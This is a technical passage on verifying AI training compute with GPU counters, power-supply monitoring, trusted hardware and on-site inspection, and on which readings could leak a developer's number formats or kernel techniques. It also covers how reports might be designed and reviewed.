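For an A100 with a declared and confirmed format of FP16, r_high and r_low are 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules, w is about 0.13 and r_hidden is 0.51. The worst case over all values of u is 1.16, which means the power reading can't rule out undeclared work that exceeds what the whole machine could do in FP16. Using the full 25-fold range in the same formula raises the worst case to about 1.9, just below the ceiling of 2, at which the power reading rules out nothing.

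Declaring the format therefore helps, but it leaves a power meter far from sufficient. Kimpson and colleagues calculate what would improve matters:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Undeclared work it can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Declared format, confirmed as FP16 | 1.16 |
| Also that any undeclared work is in FP16 | 0.66 |
| Declared format, and the verifier has re-run the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
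| Also that undeclared work costs as much energy as the INT8 model layers they measured | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip never dropped to its lowest idle power | 0.059 |

*Worst cases for an A100, as multiples of its FP16 capacity. The FP16 assumption in the second row does not carry over to the rows below it.*

Re-running the declared work gives the largest improvement that depends on evidence rather than assumptions. The verifier needs the developer's program for this, including its custom kernels, its sparsity and the format of each layer, so a developer worried about disclosing one format would have to disclose everything else too. Re-running also helps only if the verifier can observe the original chip's clock speed. Otherwise the limit stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to observe the clock from outside.

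All these figures are upper limits, and the researchers did not find a schedule that reaches them. Their matched runs show that a real A100 can fit in at least 0.41.

The first row of the table also depends on confirming the numeric format, which a power meter cannot do. The verifier would need DCGM's format-specific fields (which may not be enough for FP8 and FP4), a per-kernel profile, or the developer's code.

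### Why the total can reveal the format

If the developer reports only a trusted total of operations, without the number format, a recipient who knows the number of chips and the running time can calculate the average rate per chip. At the 30–50% of peak that Epoch AI assumes for large runs, a B200 would average 675 to 1,125 trillion operations a second in BF16 and 1,350 to 2,250 trillion in FP8. These ranges don't overlap, so an average of 1,600 trillion would point to FP8 or a narrower format.

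The result would be less clear for a real run. Developers who use narrow formats keep part of the work in BF16 and often reach a smaller share of the narrow format's peak. Judging by the speedups in *Quartet II*, an FP4 run might average only about 1.7 times the BF16 rate, which could be mistaken for FP8. But the recipient could still tell that the developer had used a format narrower than BF16. Tensor activity would make the estimate more precise, because the recipient would not have to guess how busy the chips were.

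Outsiders are less able than a verifier to do this division because they rarely know how many chips a developer used for a particular run. A published total would therefore reveal the numeric format mainly to people who already have chip records. If a verifier's staff can see both the total and those records, leaving the format off the form does little to hide it from them.

The developer could instead let the verifier calculate the operation count as six times the number of weights used per token times the number of training tokens. The Commission's guidelines also accept this kind of estimate. It doesn't require data on numeric format, busy cycles or kernels. However, it reveals the model's size and the amount of training data, which many developers also keep secret, and the verifier has to confirm both numbers some other way.

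Counters that recorded operations directly would avoid the conversion. NVIDIA's per-kernel profiler has a separate counter of this kind for each format, but collecting a full set of metrics slows the workload greatly. A host could add up the counts and report the sum, which would be enough to answer the threshold question, but anyone who knew the chip-hours could still do the same division.

### Is the declared model the one running?

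A customer who pays for a large model may want proof that the host has not substituted a smaller one, and a regulator may want to know that a model is no larger than its developer claims. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for such claims that uses per-kernel counters.

The released code, sept-usc's *Wave*, collects the counters with Nsight Compute and has run on an RTX 4090, an RTX 5080 and an H100. The measurements include operation counts for matrix multiplications and the bytes that kernels load. The program then searches for model dimensions that fit these measurements but contradict the claim. If the claim is that a model has at least 70 billion weights, for example, it searches for a smaller model that could have produced the same readings. The claim fails if the program finds one.

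The tests use versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. The program should accept a claimed minimum size 25% below the model's true size and reject one 25% above it. Similar tests cover claims about a model's maximum size. A host that replaced a 70-billion-weight model with an 8-billion-weight one would be far outside this margin. Rahman and Tajdari put the system's accuracy at 87–93%, although they describe its task as telling families of inference workload apart.

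The check for a minimum size needs only a short sample. The test model generates two tokens, and the program uses the counters from the second. A verifier could therefore make occasional spot checks and avoid most of the overhead of continuous profiling.

However, the counters expose the model's design, because the method works by recovering dimensions. They may also expose the number format. For example, a 4,096 × 12,288 layer has about 50 million weights. To process one token, the kernel performs about 101 million operations in any format, but it loads about 101 million bytes of weights in BF16 and about 50 million in FP8. The recipient can work out the layer's size from the operation count, then its storage format from the number of bytes loaded per weight. The byte count alone is not enough, because a smaller layer in BF16 can load as many bytes as a larger one in FP8.

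A check of a claim about size would reveal less if it used only operations per token, summed over all kernels and formats. Measured counts are somewhat higher than calculated ones because tensor kernels often pad small matrices to fill their tiles, so a verifier would first have to measure that effect on public models. The total would also leave out layer-by-layer detail, probably making the check easier to fool. The released tests don't compare a reduced set of counters with the full one.

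### Checking declared workloads from the power supply

A verifier can check a declaration without knowing the model's dimensions if it has recordings of the declared work. Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a language model of 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle. A probe on the power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current, and Kimpson trained a detector only on the declared work, with no examples of model training.

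The detector flags any five-second window that differs too much from its reference recordings, and raises an alarm when it has flagged three of five consecutive windows. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained undeclared training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden within token generation, after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but only about half an hour of that was token generation and the rest was idle time, so the rate of false alarms in a busy data centre could be much higher.

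An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, which isn't necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran work unrelated to AI. That is correct if the rules require every workload to be declared, but inspectors would need a procedure for following up innocent mistakes.

The reference recordings are the weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm during nearly all idle time, so the mistake was obvious. If the reference itself contains training, the monitor can miss later training with no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later test the monitor with work they know to be prohibited. The recordings should also cover several days, because in a rough test, a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the token generation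 on other days.

*ShadowScope* (2025) addresses a similar problem with GPU monitoring signals. It compares a program's execution with reference traces, but the traces vary with the inputs, the configuration and how the GPU schedules its kernels. It therefore divides the program into segments and builds the reference from them. For a compliance check, smaller segments might reduce false alarms, but the references would come closer to a catalogue of the developer's kernels.

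A check based on references could also reveal when a developer improves its software. A new attention kernel or a switch from BF16 to FP8 changes how the current rises and falls, and if the change is large enough, the old reference no longer matches. The developer then has to ask for a new recording, which would tell the verifier the date of the change and let it compare the old and new traces. Kimpson's experiments did not include a software update, so it is unclear how large a change must be to set off an alarm.

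### What "privacy-preserving" has meant so far

Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine signals as privacy-preserving because the monitor measures only the physical effects of computing and has no access to the model's weights, training data, application code or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). This argument is reasonable for those items, but number formats and kernel techniques also have physical effects. Rahman and Tajdari did not test whether their signals reveal either one.

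One of their results suggests that such a test would be worthwhile. Their comparison of 286 workloads included models converted to other number formats, and the conversion changed the number of operations per byte. The nine signals don't include that figure, but they do include power and memory use, which can also change with the format. At one reading a second, the signals can't show individual kernels that last a few milliseconds, but they could show that training steps had become shorter if each step takes several seconds.

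The current probe collects much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well after they cut the number of readings by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 a second. At that rate, a trace would contain about 285 readings for FlashAttention, which took 7.3 milliseconds in Dao and colleagues' test on an A100, and about 1,600 for standard attention. If an analyst could locate the attention step in the trace, its length might show that the faster kernel was used.

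Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover the architecture and even the weights of neural networks, and other work that reconstructed users' text from which experts a model selected. These were deliberate attacks, some with different sensors, so they don't prove that a probe on a busy server's power cable leaks as much. But they are a good reason not to assume that a signal is harmless just because it is measured outside the chip. Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson report testing for leaks of numeric formats or kernels.

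*Wave* has "privacy-preserving" in its full title, but its released experiments cover only the relationship between counters and model dimensions, the claims about size, and the slowdown from profiling, not what else the counters reveal. One plots how operation counts change with the width and number of layers of a Llama model, details a developer might want to protect. The method can keep weights and prompts private, but a verifier with the raw counters learns a good deal about the architecture.

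A leakage test would be easy to add to any of these studies. Researchers could train the same model in BF16 and in FP8, using both standard attention and FlashAttention with each format, and record the signals they already use. They could then train a second classifier to guess the format and the kernel from those signals. If it did no better than chance on models it had not seen, the developer would have some evidence that the signals are safe to share. Until someone runs that test, the exposure in the table below is only inferred.

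| Verifier's question | Least revealing readings likely to answer it | Technique they may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Is this chip training? | Nine NVML signals once a second, or statistics calculated from them | Hints about model size from memory; possibly the date of a change that shortens training steps |
| Is it training, if the verifier can't trust the operator's software? | Current trace from the verifier's own probe | Possibly the duration of individual kernels |
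| Did training exceed a threshold in operations? | Total tensor activity, clock speed, time and number format | The number format |
| The same question, answered from the model's design | Weights used per token and number of training tokens | Model size and amount of data, but no format or kernel |
| Did training exceed a bit-weighted threshold? | Total tensor activity, clock speed and time | Overall efficiency; on Rubin, also whether the format is narrower than BF16 |
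| Is the model as large as declared? | Operations per token, added up over all kernels and formats | Weights used per token; the full set of per-kernel counters would also expose dimensions and format |
| Is only declared work running? | Current trace and reference recordings of every declared workload | Dates of software changes; possibly kernel durations |

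## Choosing what a counter report may contain

The readings a verifier needs may not be safe for a developer to release. Number formats and kernel changes often show up only when someone combines several fields that look harmless separately. A reviewer who approves fields one at a time will miss these combinations, so it is safer to start with what the developer needs to keep secret and check which fields could together reveal it.

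### Reviewing a proposed report

The same five steps work for drawing up a report and for judging one that another party has proposed.

1. Name the secret. "Our efficiency methods" is too vague to test, but "we moved from BF16 to FP8 in March" is a fact that someone can try to discover.
2. List every field with its number, unit and averaging interval, and include any labels, such as machine names.
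3. Work out what each field reveals alone and then in combination with the others. Ratios between fields and changes over time need the most attention.
4. Decide who will see the report, and list what those people already know from invoices, chip records or published papers.
5. Give a sample to someone who does not know the secret and ask them to infer it.

Suppose a cloud host rents 1,000 B200s to a developer training a model with 30 billion weights. The host proposes to send a regulator a daily report that would let it estimate how much compute the run has used. On 10 March the developer moves most of its matrix multiplications from BF16 to FP8 and wants to keep the change secret.

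| Proposed field | 9 March | 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Total tensor activity (DCGM 1004) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Half-precision tensor activity (DCGM 1014) | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Clock, as a share of the rated speed | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Energy per GPU | 22.8 kWh | 22.3 kWh |
| Tokens processed per GPU | 486 million | 782 million |

*Invented daily figures. They assume that FP8 work does not count towards field 1014.*

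The developer objects to field 1014, because comparing it with field 1004 shows that only a quarter of the tensor work is still in half precision. The host agrees to drop it, but the regulator can still divide the tokens by the tensor activity and the clock, and would find that the chips processed 1.75 times as many tokens per busy tensor cycle after the change. A B200 does twice as much work per cycle in FP8 as in BF16, so about 75% of the busy cycles must now be in FP8, which field 1014 would also have shown. The regulator doesn't need to know the model's size, as long as it stayed the same.

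Leaving the clock out of the report as well barely helps, because the estimate only moves from 75% to 79%. If the host also leaves out tensor activity, the regulator can still see that the chips process 64% more tokens per kilowatt-hour from 10 March. Better kernels could also cause that, so the regulator would learn the date and size of an efficiency gain but not its cause.

The report should leave out the token count. Without it and field 1014, the regulator sees tensor activity fall by a tenth and energy by 2%, which ordinary variation could explain. The regulator then can't tell how many operations the chips performed, but it may not need to, because it can calculate a ceiling by assuming that all the work ran in FP4, the B200's fastest format. At the 9 March readings, 1,000 B200s would need 286 days to reach 10²⁶ operations even in FP4. Until then, the regulator knows that the run is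 below a 10²⁶ threshold whatever format the developer uses. For a run closer to the threshold, the ceiling would be too high to show whether the run had crossed it.

The fifth step requires more than one sample, because a single correct guess could be luck. The developer could prepare reports from a dozen small training runs, some with a change of format and others with a different change, such as a new attention kernel. One analyst would use the reports to sort the runs by type of change, and another would try to sort them using only public information. If the first does no better than the second, the reports probably add little. Both analysts should have the tools a rival would have, including AI agents, and a reward for succeeding.

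### Withholding fields or delaying them

Withholding a field makes the verifier's estimate less precise, as it did in the example. Averaging over a longer interval reduces precision less. If the host sends a single monthly figure for activity multiplied by clock speed and time, the regulator can still calculate the ceiling but can no longer see what happened on 10 March.

Delaying a counter report protects a technique that will soon be public anyway. Some attention techniques have spread within about half a year, so a rival would often learn little new from a report delayed by six months. But a late report can't help enforce a rule meant to stop a run before it finishes.

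The developer could also use the delay to alter the readings. To rule this out, it can send the verifier a hash of each day's readings straight away. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the code. When the developer later hands over the readings, the verifier recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the one sent earlier. The developer should add a long random number to each day's readings before hashing them. Otherwise, the verifier could try every plausible set of readings until one matched.

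Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a similar scheme for records of network traffic in AI data centres. The verifier holds only hashes of the records and later picks some at random to check, so the developer has to keep them all accurate but doesn't have to disclose most of them.

### A total from trusted hardware

Another option is to keep the detailed counts inside the chip and release only their sum. O'Gara and colleagues describe two parts that could do this. One is a secure meter, a performance counter that the chip's owner can't reset. The other is a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Writing every operation to permanent memory would be slow and wear the memory out, so they suggest saving the count about once an hour and using a capacitor to power a final save if the power fails.

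The third part is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a chip where a program can run without interference from the machine's owner. The program would read the operation count for each number format, add the counts together and sign the total with a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier would receive only the total. A large training run uses thousands of chips, and O'Gara and colleagues treat combining the signed totals as an open research question.

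A yes-or-no answer reveals less than a total, but only if the verifier can't ask too often. Suppose 10,000 B200s run at 40% of their peak, and the hardware reports every day whether the run has passed 10²⁶ operations. The answer changes to yes after 129 days if the run uses BF16 and after 64 days if it uses FP8. Anyone who knows the number of chips and the start date can work out the format from the date of the first yes. The parties could avoid this by agreeing that the verifier will ask only once, at the end of the run.

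*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) lists the main assumptions a verifier has to make. The verifier must trust whoever controls the chip vendor's signing keys, because they can produce a valid report for any program without having the chip. It must also trust how the vendor designed and made the hardware, which outsiders can't inspect. Finally, it must assume that the developer hasn't physically tampered with the machine. The original purpose of TEEs was to resist hostile software, but a developer with the machine in its own building can attach equipment to the memory connections. The developer also has to trust the same hardware not to leak the detailed counts.

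The signed report only identifies the program that the chip loaded, so someone still has to check that the program adds up the counts correctly. Settings that the signature doesn't cover can also change what the program does. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system.

A report on one virtual machine also contains no information about a second one on the same hardware. In Gloria Z's example, an operator hides 1% of the capacity of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. The hidden capacity would perform 10²⁴ operations, a limit in one proposed treaty, in a little under four months. The secure meter therefore has to count all the work on the chip, not just the work in the approved program.

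Rival governments are unlikely to accept a chip made by the other side. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's alternative, each side puts its own computer in an isolated room at the developer's site. Both computers receive the same data, and a result leaves the room only if their results match. A splitter in the outgoing optical cable gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives.

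This alternative uses existing hardware, while secure meters would have to wait for a new generation of chips. Cankaya aims to keep the alternative's cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored machines. But the counter readings could be false even if two computers agree on their sum. Cankaya's system addresses this by recording network traffic and re-running sampled workloads, which requires the developer to bring its models and code into the room.

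### Reading the counters on site

An inspector who visits the data centre can read detailed counters and take away only the conclusion. The developer displays DCGM's running totals on a screen, the inspector calculates the operation count on site, and both sign a form that contains only the agreed result.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has similar rules for inspecting factories with trade secrets. A state under a challenge inspection can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. An AI agreement could likewise let the inspector check whether a total exceeds a threshold but not copy the breakdown by numeric format.

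The main weakness is that inspectors remember what they see. An inspector might forget a table of activity ratios but is unlikely to forget that a leading developer trains in FP4. Secrecy agreements and limits on working for competitors reduce this risk but don't remove it. Cankaya suggests that developers could require inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another, but would rather automate as much as possible because visits don't scale to millions of workloads a day.

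The inspector also needs some evidence that the counters work. An inspector could run NVIDIA's dcgmproftester, which puts a known load on a GPU, and check that the right fields rise. This would catch a faulty setup, but not a developer that reports true readings during the test and false ones the rest of the time.

### Counters under confidential computing

A developer that mainly wants to hide its methods from the cloud host can rent GPUs in confidential-computing mode, which runs the work in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists a model's architecture, as well as its weights, among the things such a system has to protect when it serves the model. It also lists performance counters among the features that an attacker might use to get around the protection.

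As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), NVIDIA disables the counters in full confidential mode for this reason. DCGM's profiling fields and Nsight Compute rely on these counters, so neither should be available to the host or the tenant. A server's separate management controller, which technicians use remotely, can normally read a GPU's performance counters too. In confidential mode, the GPU gives it only anonymous information about the card's health.

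Nertney and Mandakolathur don't list which readings count as card health. They probably include temperature and power, and energy was one of the revealing fields in the example above. A developer should ask the host for the exact list or test one machine to find out. A host can also measure electricity at the server's power supply, and no GPU setting can prevent that.

Developers still need counters to tune their kernels, so NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps encryption on and makes the counters available. A tenant can detect this mode before loading a model because, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), a GPU in development mode identifies itself as such and fails attestation, the check of a chip's identity and settings. A developer can therefore tune its kernels on a machine in development mode and refuse to run its real model on any machine that fails the check.

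Confidential mode slows a model only slightly when it is serving users. On an eight-GPU Blackwell Ultra server, NVIDIA measured a minimal loss of throughput with an open model of 397 billion weights. The mode is harder to use for large training runs. The August 2025 release allowed one GPU per confidential virtual machine, or eight Hopper GPUs in a separate mode that left the traffic between them unencrypted. It also didn't support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without going through the main processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a Blackwell mode that encrypts the traffic among up to eight GPUs, but a frontier training run needs thousands.

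Switching the counters off also prevents the verifier from using them. The verifier would then need a power meter, the developer's own records, or a future confidential mode that releases a signed total.

### Penrose

McDougall and colleagues designed a system called Penrose to give a chip designer counter data from GPUs in everyday use without revealing which customers run which applications. An independent server adds up the data from GPU users who have agreed to join, and the chip designer receives the sums.

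The first step is to recognise when two users are running the same application. A program on each user's machine records the names of up to 10,000 kernels in the order they run. It puts every sequence of eight consecutive names through 100 different hash functions and keeps only the smallest result from each function. Two runs of one application share most of their eight-name sequences, so most of the 100 results match even if different inputs changed a few kernels. The server compares these results and groups similar runs without seeing any kernel names.

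Someone could still guess a common sequence of public kernels, hash it and look for a match. A developer can prevent this by disguising its kernel names when it compiles the program. McDougall and colleagues knew of no option in NVIDIA's compiler for doing this, so developers would need an extra tool.

The program then measures one kernel in every 10,000, choosing a new random starting point every ten minutes so that different users cover different kernels. It uses only counters that the chip can read in a single pass, of which the A100 has 51. Each measurement adds to a histogram with 128 bins, one of which might count the kernels whose memory use fell within a narrow range. After 10,000 measurements, or about 50 minutes of work at the average kernel length in the tests, the program encrypts the histogram and sends it.

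Penrose uses Paillier encryption, which allows someone to add numbers without decrypting them. To encrypt a count c, the program picks a random number r and calculates

**E(c) = gᶜ × rⁿ mod n²**

where g and n make up the chip designer's public key. Multiplying two encrypted counts adds the exponents of g, so E(c₁) × E(c₂) is a valid encryption of c₁ + c₂. The aggregation server multiplies the encrypted counts bin by bin and passes on the result. Only the chip designer has the private key, and it receives only the combined histogram. Users send their data through Tor, a network that hides where a message came from, and take a new route for each message.

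McDougall and colleagues measured the slowdown on a real A100 with 154 AI applications. It averaged 0.045% and reached 7% in the worst case. Measuring one kernel in 1,000 instead raised the average to 7.55%.

They then simulated 100,000 GPUs, each active a tenth of the time, running 2,000 applications copied from the original 154. Their headline figure is that Penrose recorded a given counter for over 99% of the applications' kernels within 8 hours, but their detailed results show that this took 8 to 24 hours, depending on which applications were most popular. Ten counters would take about ten days. A smaller trial on 32 real A100s also achieved full coverage within hours. One aggregation server, which costs about $6,000 a year, can handle all 100,000 GPUs.

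The privacy guarantee assumes that the parties are honest but curious, meaning they follow the rules but may try to learn what they can from the data they receive. It also assumes that the aggregation server and the chip designer do not collude. If the server gave the designer the individual histograms before adding them up, the designer could decrypt every one. Rounding the readings or adding random noise would give some protection even then, but McDougall and colleagues rejected noise because it made the histograms less useful in their experiments.

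Penrose works because many users run the same applications, and its designers acknowledge that coverage breaks down if every user runs something different. A leading developer may be the only company running its training program, in which case the "combined" histogram would come from thousands of that developer's GPUs and no one else's. The chip designer would not receive the developer's name, but it could make a good guess because it knows which customers bought large numbers of its newest chips.

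Penrose hides who sent each message, so the server can't count how many companies contributed to a histogram. This rules out the obvious fix of releasing a histogram only if it has a minimum number of contributors, such as 20 companies.

Penrose's users are anonymous volunteers, but an inspector has to know whose chips produced the readings and that none are missing. The inspector must also allow for a developer lying. McDougall and colleagues note that a user could submit false histograms, and suggest that chips such as the H100 could sign their readings to prevent this. An inspector could still use Penrose's encrypted addition to total a developer's operations across its data centres. Each data centre would encrypt its count, a third party would add the encrypted counts, and the inspector would be able to decrypt only the sum. That would hide how the developer divides its work between sites,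 but the inspector would still need a reason to believe each count.

### How a safe report becomes unsafe

A report can pass the review and still start revealing secrets later, for example if the recipient also serves the developer's rivals. NVIDIA sells to nearly every large AI developer and already receives format-specific readings from machines enrolled in Fleet Intelligence. Suppose its engineers notice that one customer's chips achieve unusually high tensor activity on attention, work out why and improve cuDNN. Every rival would get the improvement in the next release, even though nobody leaked a document or meant any harm. A contract can limit the readings to fault-finding and keep them from the teams that write the libraries, but a customer would struggle to check that the vendor complies.

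Someone may also combine the report with information published later. In the B200 example, the version without token counts protected the developer's secret. If the developer later publishes the model's size and total number of training tokens, anyone who kept the reports can calculate the average number of operations per busy tensor cycle, and from that roughly how much of the run was in FP8. Two reports can also be combined. If one covers the whole fleet and another covers everything except one cluster, subtracting the second from the first gives that cluster's figures. Developers therefore need a record of everything they have released, and should check each new report and publication against it. Deadlines for deleting old reports also help, if recipients keep to them.

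New chips can also change what a report contains. If an agreement permits "all tensor fields" and the next generation adds an FP8 field, the developer has agreed to disclose that field without discussing it. NVIDIA warns users not to assume that different GPU generations support the same fields. An agreement should therefore exclude every field it doesn't list, and require a new review whenever the chip or the driver changes.

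The same list can reveal more on a new chip. Moving all the tensor work from BF16 to FP8 at most doubles the tokens per busy cycle on a B200, but could more than quadruple them on Rubin. Repeating the fifth step with a sample from the new chip would show the difference.

### Objections from developers and verifiers

Developers worry that whoever receives the data will leak it or become a target for spies. O'Gara and colleagues share this concern and expect that leaks could help rivals advance faster, and that even the fear of leaks could make developers rush to stay ahead. Releasing only a total limits what can be stolen, but developers also have to believe that the hardware releases nothing else. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the design of the reporting mechanism and sending nothing without the owner's knowledge. They also argue that reliable checks can reduce the pressure to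 race, because each developer can see that its competitors are keeping to the rules.

In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave agencies with legal authority a way to listen in. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because of technical weaknesses. A counter report is much less intrusive because it doesn't include anyone's conversations, but a vague or open-ended list of fields would raise the same suspicion.

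A developer might prefer a chip that enforces the limit itself and reports nothing. O'Gara and colleagues include this option, which leaks less information than any report. However, an error could then stop a legitimate training run that costs millions of dollars a day, rather than just producing a wrong number in a report.

Verifiers have the opposite complaint, that a single total is too coarse. Cankaya expects that total training operations, or the split between training and inference, will not be enough to catch covert development, because neither figure identifies which model ran or what it did. The system Cankaya proposes therefore captures evidence of every workload. This is a good argument when the rules concern particular models or uses, but a trustworthy total is enough to check a simple compute threshold.

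A verifier may also suspect that the developer withheld a field because it would expose a violation. To address this, the developer can record every field, even those it doesn't disclose, and give the verifier hashes of the full readings. The verifier then picks a few days at random, and an inspector examines the full readings for those days on site. By checking ten days, the inspector would have a 65% chance of catching a developer that had falsified the readings for a tenth of all days, assuming the inspector can recognise a false reading.

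Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as a reboot that reset a counter or a driver that changed a field's definition. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as cheating, but would deter nobody if the developer could dismiss every mismatch as a fault. The parties should therefore agree in advance what happens after a mismatch. The developer might first recalculate the total, then release hourly figures for the disputed days, and finally let an inspector read the per-format counters on site.
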